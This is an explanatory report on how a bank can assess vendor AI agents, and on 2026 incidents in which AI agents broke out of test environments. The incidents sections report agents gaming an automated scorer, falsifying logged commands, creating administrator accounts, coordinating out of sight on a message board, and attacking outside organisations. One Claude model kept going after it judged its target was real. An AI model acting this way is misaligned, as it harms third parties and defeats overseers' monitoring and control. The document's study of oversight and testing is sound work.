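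Assessing the parts separately can also miss a risk that arises from combining them. Ramasamy S, another individual respondent, warned that several low-risk AI components can together produce a high-risk action. At the bank, one program might summarise a complaint, a second might judge whether it is valid and a third might pay. Ramasamy proposed technically enforced limits on what a system may do without approval, and any sub-agents it starts would inherit those limits. Without that inheritance, an agent with a $500 limit might pass the task to a sub-agent that has none.

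EthicAI, a British company that assesses organisations' AI, told the FSB that an independent assessor can see a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI too has a commercial interest in buyers believing this. The bank can check for such a gap with little effort by asking the vendor to demonstrate a few of the controls it describes, such as blocking a payment or revoking the agent's access.

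### Displayed reasoning or records of actions

According to AIUC, the FSB's draft relied in three places on a model's written account of its reasoning, often called a chain of thought. The draft suggested logging these accounts as extra documentation for generative AI, tracing an agent's full reasoning path to explain its decisions, and recording the reasoning whenever an agent decides something on its own. But an annex to the draft cautioned that the displayed reasoning may differ from the steps the model actually took.

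AIUC wanted the FSB to resolve this by preferring records of actions, permissions, approvals and consequences. AIUC would allow summaries of the model's reasoning as a supplement, provided readers treat them as unverified. It also pointed out that storing the reasoning word for word can expose private, legally privileged or proprietary information.

MSP Advisory agreed that reasoning traces should not count as evidence fit for an examiner. It proposed a general test for a bank's documentation. Each record should date from the time of the event, show who was responsible, and be protected from undetected changes. An outsider should then be able to reconstruct what the bank decided and which risks it accepted, without help from the people involved.

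There is still a case for keeping the agent's reasoning in high-risk uses. Suppose the agent credits a customer $400 and explains that the shop charged the customer twice. The record of its tool calls shows that it never opened the list of transactions. The explanation does not prove a double charge, but an investigator can compare it with the record and see that the agent invented its reason. Without the explanation, the investigator would know only that the agent had paid without checking.

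The bank should therefore insist on the record of actions and treat the reasoning as a possible source of clues. It should also decide who may read the reasoning, which could contain a customer's medical or financial details.

### Reading the vendor's three documents

In this invented example, the bank plans to launch the agent in December 2026 and asks the vendor for all three documents in full.

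| Document | What the bank looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and Statement of Applicability | Scope, accreditation, expiry date, version of the statement, controls left out | All the vendor's AI products are in scope, and the statement includes event logs |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Criteria chosen, systems described, period, exceptions, controls left to customers | Security only; the period ended on 30 September; 2 of 25 sampled changes lacked approval; customers set their own credit limits |
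| AIUC-1 certificate and test results | Agent, model version, tools, release of the standard, optional controls, latest quarterly test | The July 2026 release; a $100 limit and a dummy ledger; no human approval of tool calls; last test on 10 November |

The bank then learns that the vendor switched to a new model on 20 November. The ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates are still valid, but none of the tests behind them covers the version the bank is about to use.

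The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the bank some confidence that the vendor has a process for assessing the new model. The bank can ask to see that assessment. It should also ask what the vendor chose to log.

The SOC 2 exceptions are directly relevant to the model switch because they concern changes that nobody approved. Two of the 25 sampled changes (8%) lacked approval, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 26%. If the vendor made 200 changes that year, between 2 and 52 of them may have lacked approval. The bank should ask whether anyone approved the new model. It should also ask what the two changes were, because a missing approval matters much more for a change to the payment tool than for a change of font.

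The report covers only security, so it gives little evidence that the agent credits the right amounts. An easily overlooked line about customers' controls makes the bank responsible for the $500 limit. The AIUC-1 testers tried to break a $100 limit in the vendor's setup, so nobody outside the bank has tested the limit the bank will rely on.

Zeltser gives buyers similar advice in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He recommends finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If a document says only "the agent", he warns, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses. He would also:

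- examine the testing behind the safety and society requirements, where documents alone can be enough to satisfy the standard
- check that the vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001 as well
- ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The last request is the most valuable for this bank because the retest date shows the gap before the model switch. Even a vendor with nothing to hide might hesitate to share details of successful attacks. The bank could instead accept a summary of the number of tests for each kind of failure, the number failed and the date of any repair.

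### What the bank has to test itself

The bank should test the agent in a copy of its own systems, with its own limits and permissions. Testers could ask for a $501 credit, two $300 credits on one dispute, and another customer's transactions. They could also hide an instruction in a receipt that the customer uploads. They should confirm in the ledger that no money moved, because a refusal in the chat doesn't prove it.

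They should then check the approval triggers. A $250 credit should wait for a person to approve it, even if nobody is on duty overnight. If the agent pays after an hour without an answer, the trigger only delays the payment and doesn't require approval.

Someone should also stop the agent while it is working and time how long the stop takes. Stephen T cites a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. About 34% named protocols for shutting a model down as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for, and about 38% named reporting an AI failure to regulators. Respondents were naming their institution's weakest area, so the results don't show how many banks lack a working way to stop an agent, but they do suggest that a bank should test its own before relying on it.

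The time matters because it limits the possible loss. Among the measures of exposure AIUC proposed to the FSB are the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and the time needed to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. For the bank, these give a simple ceiling:

maximum loss before the stop = limit per credit × credits per hour × hours until the agent stops

If the agent can make 60 credits an hour and staff take four hours to notice and stop a fault, the ceiling is $500 × 60 × 4 = $120,000. If an alert reduces the time to 15 minutes, the ceiling falls to $7,500. The bank cannot get this figure from the vendor's certificates, because it depends on the bank's limits and on how quickly its staff respond. The bank may lose less if it recovers some of the money, but the ceiling omits other harms, such as the cost of correcting wrongly rejected claims.

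Foveal Risk Advisory criticised the FSB's draft for treating human oversight purely as an internal matter, when an agent's unauthorised action can also affect a customer's payment rights. The bank should therefore also check what happens to the customer after a mistake. For example, if the agent debited the wrong account, the customer should be able to reach a person with the authority to return the money the same day.

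Finally, the bank can apply MSP Advisory's test by giving the records of ten disputes to an employee who had no part in the project. If that employee can't work out what the agent did, who approved it and why the bank allowed it, a supervisor probably couldn't either.

AIUC recommends ending such a review with a written decision that names the unresolved problems and the person responsible. The bank might approve the agent for credits up to $100 and raise the limit to $500 after three months without a serious error. The $500 limit would match the one AIUC's testers used, although the model would still differ from the one they tested.

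### Changes that call for a new assessment

AIUC asked the FSB to define a "material change" as one that could alter an AI system's risk, its controls or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. Its list of examples is long, and includes new models, tools, data, permissions and groups of customers, as well as incidents and new threats. It usually prefers to repeat only the affected checks, provided the firm can show that the rest of the system is unchanged. For the disputes agent, this might work as follows:

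| Change | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or main instructions | All tests of the agent's behaviour, including attacks and ordinary disputes |
| New tool or connection | Tests of permissions, forbidden actions and logs for that tool |
| Limit raised from $500 to $1,000 | Tests of the cap and approval triggers, and the calculation of possible loss |
| Launch in another country | Tests in the new language, and a review of local payment rights |
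| Serious error or near miss | Tests of the control that failed, and of other agents that rely on it |

A new model is the hardest change to contain because it could alter any of the agent's judgements. A technical cap in the bank's ledger should still work, but the agent might accept weaker evidence from customers or reject more valid claims.

The bank also has to learn about the change in time to test it. Its contract could require 30 days' notice of a new model and let the bank keep the old version while it tests. Suppose the vendor releases a new model every four weeks and the bank takes a week to test each one. If releases go live immediately, the bank runs an untested version a quarter of the time. Holding each release back until the tests are complete avoids this but leaves the bank a week behind. Waiting could be the wrong choice when a release repairs a dangerous security flaw, so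 the contract should allow urgent fixes to go live early, with tighter limits on the agent until the bank has tested them.

Smaller banks will object that they cannot afford this for every product. The FSB's answer is that checks should be proportionate, and an agent that only tells customers when a branch opens clearly needs fewer. Banks could also share the cost of examining a vendor through a pooled audit. But a small bank whose agent can move money still has to test its own limits on the agent, which is likely to be much cheaper than auditing the vendor.

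### Whether certificates predict fewer failures

Buyers would find certificates more useful if they knew how often certified agents fail compared with uncertified ones. Zeltser offers no evidence on this, or on whether certificates change what buyers choose. He describes AIUC-1 as a new certification that has yet to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and says the clearest reason for a vendor to get it would be that buyers ask for it. Such demand would not show that the certificate is worth having.

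A convincing comparison would need hundreds of agents in each group. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, a researcher would need to follow roughly 430 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the vendors that seek certification may be more careful, and their agents would have failed less often without it. Following the same agents before and after certification, or comparing vendors that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, would be more informative.

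The researcher would also need vendors and buyers to count failures the same way. One bank might record a blocked $501 credit as a near miss while another records nothing. AIUC asked the FSB to encourage a common minimum classification of incidents and near misses, covering what failed, how long it took to notice, which configuration was running and which control limited the loss. If firms shared these records and noted which agents were certified at the time, outsiders could begin to test whether certification makes a difference.

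## Oversight in practice: incidents and surveys set against the schemes

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for research and testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The published timelines record who noticed each break-in and how long that took. The companies had logs of their agents' actions but were slow to look at them or to act on what they saw.

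### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of its production systems while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running them in isolated environments without direct internet access, and had left out some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in it, used it to get onto the internet, and left messages there for one another.

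The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

- 26 May: agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: after heavy agent activity has crashed the service, another alert leads staff to discover that agents have administrator rights. OpenAI takes the service offline and starts to repair it.
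- 7 July: the cybersecurity tests resume.
- 8 July: agents are back on the internet and set up a new message board.
- 19 July: an alert about other activity, inside OpenAI's own network, starts a new investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had already noticed the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring. At that point it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

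OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not unregistered, but it did not know that they had formed a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A register could have listed all 1,200 agents accurately without showing that they had formed a group. The agents had also set up accounts of their own, including 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff removed on 20 July.

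The limit on internet access failed in the same way as the retailer's gateway, which some payments bypass through an old direct connection. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet directly, the agent went through the package service instead.

Monitoring failed mostly after the alerts had been raised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered, although another team had seen some of it in May.

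Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Adversarial tests like AIUC's usually have someone try to trick the agent. These agents went wrong on tasks that nobody had designed as a trap, so a tester should also give an agent an ordinary task that it cannot finish and see whether it stops.

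### Reasoning as an alarm

OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and a different kind of failure might be harder to catch.

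The incident also matters to the dispute about logging a model's reasoning, because the action records that AIUC prefers may not be fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made some entries show a different command from the one that ran. They describe the falsification as small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see, though the two findings may concern different records.

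OpenAI reports that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. AIUC is right that such text cannot prove what an agent did, but an investigator can use it to decide which actions to check. The incident also strengthens the case for tamper-evident logs, which are optional under AIUC-1.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

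OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

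It therefore took OpenAI up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in. The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident. That duty did not apply here, but it suggests a company can be expected to report one faster than OpenAI did.

Services Australia did not itself detect the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend".

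The limits on this agent plainly failed, but what they should have been is less clear. A refund agent needs one payment system and a few databases, so its owner can list them and block everything else. A research agent has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance. Its owner could instead restrict what it may do there, for example by letting it read published pages but not run commands on someone else's server.

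### Anthropic's test runs

Anthropic began to review 141,006 earlier test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). By 24 July, Anthropic had found three runs in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest from April. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and notified the organisations on 27 July.

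 Six runs were involved, as Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports.

 One of the three break-ins extended over four of them.

Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, ran the exercises, in which a model had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and neither knew until the July review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

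The models reacted differently when they reached real systems. One stopped after concluding that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise. Another worked out that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on, though in some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Companies using these models therefore can't rely on a model's own judgement to limit what it does.

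Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. That description is fair for how the models got onto the internet, but less fair for the model that continued.

Anthropic could review the runs in July because it had kept the transcripts. Sampling them would probably not have helped. If an auditor had drawn 25 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read a share *s* of the runs such that:

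1 − (1 − *s*)⁶ = 0.95, so *s* ≈ 0.39

That is about 55,000 runs. Trying to open an outside website from one of the test machines would have been far easier. This tests the limit itself, as submitting a $201 refund to the retailer's payment system does, and it would have exposed the open connection on any machine that had one.

### Who noticed

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
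|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June | April, for the earliest |
| AI company found out | 20 July | By 12 August | 23 to 24 July |
| Time taken | 9 days | Up to 54 days | At least 12 weeks, for the earliest |
| What led to it | An alert about other activity | A review of past runs | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Affected organisation told | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach |
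| Had it already noticed? | Yes | No | No, for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third |

Companies that run agents can't rely on victims to alert them to an attack. The quickest response to any of these attacks came from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Its security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude published it, but 15 outside systems had run it by then.

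AIUC lists new threats among the reasons it recommends repeating an assessment, and Anthropic's review is a good example. Anthropic's systems had not changed, but a competitor's incident gave the company a reason to check an assumption about them.

### Controls that bear on these failures

Several of the schemes have provisions on the weaknesses behind these incidents:

| Weakness | Relevant provision | What it leaves open |
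|---|---|---|
| Many agents shared one credential for the package service | CEK-11 in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix; separate agent identities in AIUC-1 | AIUC-1 makes separate identities optional |
| Agents got round the block on internet access | AIS-13 in the matrix; B006 in AIUC-1 | Whether the isolation withstands flaws that nobody knows about yet |
| Staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue | Corrective action under ISO/IEC 42001; failure plans under AIUC-1 | When staff must stop an agent |
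| A partner's machines were online by mistake | Supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company checks the partner's set-up |

Following these provisions might not have prevented the incidents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws that were unknown at the time.

An audit might not have caught the problem with the alerts either. Suppose an accountant preparing a SOC 2 report had picked the alert of 27 June to test whether staff investigate alerts. The accountant could well have recorded no exception, because the tool had worked, staff had found the right cause, and someone had decided what to do. The weak point was the decision to let the run continue, and an auditor can fault that decision only if there is a rule about when to stop.

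OpenAI has now written such a rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something, so an agent could run for up to about an hour after detection. For the bank's disputes agent, which can credit $500 up to 60 times an hour, that would limit the loss to $30,000. ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1, SOC 2 and the Alliance's matrix set no comparable deadline, but a buyer could put one in a contract.

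The incident also shows a weakness in reasoning from clean test results. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. After 5,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%, and at that rate 20,000 agents would produce about 12 escapes. This calculation also treats each agent separately, but these agents shared what they found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

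*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) reports that IANS's advisers think OpenAI left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. In October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices that answer part of that question.

### Certificates and internal agents

All three incidents involved internal agents, while most of the schemes focus on what a company sells. AIUC-1 covers the agents a company submits. A SOC 2 report describes a system that serves customers, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. A company could therefore properly receive a favourable SOC 2 report for a period when its research agents were attacking someone else.

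The Cloud Security Alliance's register has a similar boundary, as it is for AI in the services that companies offer. Anthropic had a listing there by May 2026, but a buyer should not assume that such a listing covers test machines run by a partner.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification could cover internal agents, because a company can include its research and testing in the scope. If the scope includes only products, the certificate gives no assurance about research agents, so the incidents do not contradict it. If the scope included research, a buyer can ask which part of the management system auditors found at fault in the next audit and what the company changed.

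Test results for a product may also be a poor guide to how the same model acts in a laboratory. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These are OpenAI's own results, but they support AIUC's argument that an assessment should record the exact configuration.

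The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack also had a limited scope. It was carried out by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts, and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The account of what staff saw in May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements, though the company had little to gain from admitting that it missed the signs.

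METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. This count is a minimum because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and METR heard about.

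### What surveys can measure

Surveys of ordinary companies usually ask whether they know which agents they run, log what the agents do and can stop them. OpenAI could probably have answered yes to all three in June. It had launched the agents and kept records it could search later, and its on-call staff considered stopping the run. A survey would reveal more by asking when the company last stopped an agent, how long that took, and how long its oldest serious alert had gone without a decision.

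The Cloud Security Alliance's January survey shows that respondents' confidence is weak evidence that they can see their agents. Of those surveyed, 68% were highly confident that they could, and 82% had recently found unknown agents, so at least 50% (68 + 82 − 100) were in both groups. Some may have been confident because of the discovery, if it led them to improve their search.

If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 82% would be about four percentage points, but who answered and what they were asked could matter more. People who worry about unknown agents may be more likely to take part. Respondents may also differ on what counts as an agent, with some including every chatbot that has a search function and others only programs that can change data. The survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells agent discovery and benefits from alarming answers. Respondents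 have an incentive to give reassuring answers about their own visibility, but these biases may not cancel out.

The same caution applies to the finding that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time register, which comes from a survey commissioned by the vendor Strata. An organisation could truthfully report keeping such a register even if it was incomplete. The retailer, for example, could update its list of 12 agents every minute and still omit three of the 15 it has.

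No respondent can count agents they don't know about, but a company can estimate the number by searching twice in different ways. Suppose the retailer finds ten agents in its network records and nine in its spending and account records, with six on both lists. The second search found six of the first ten, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all agents, its nine finds imply a total of:

9 / 0.6 = 15

The two lists contain 13 different agents, so about two would still be missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all agents are equally easy to find. Both searches would probably miss a short script that runs a model on a laptop, with no network traffic and no bill, and the estimate would be too low. An auditor could still compare the estimate with the register.
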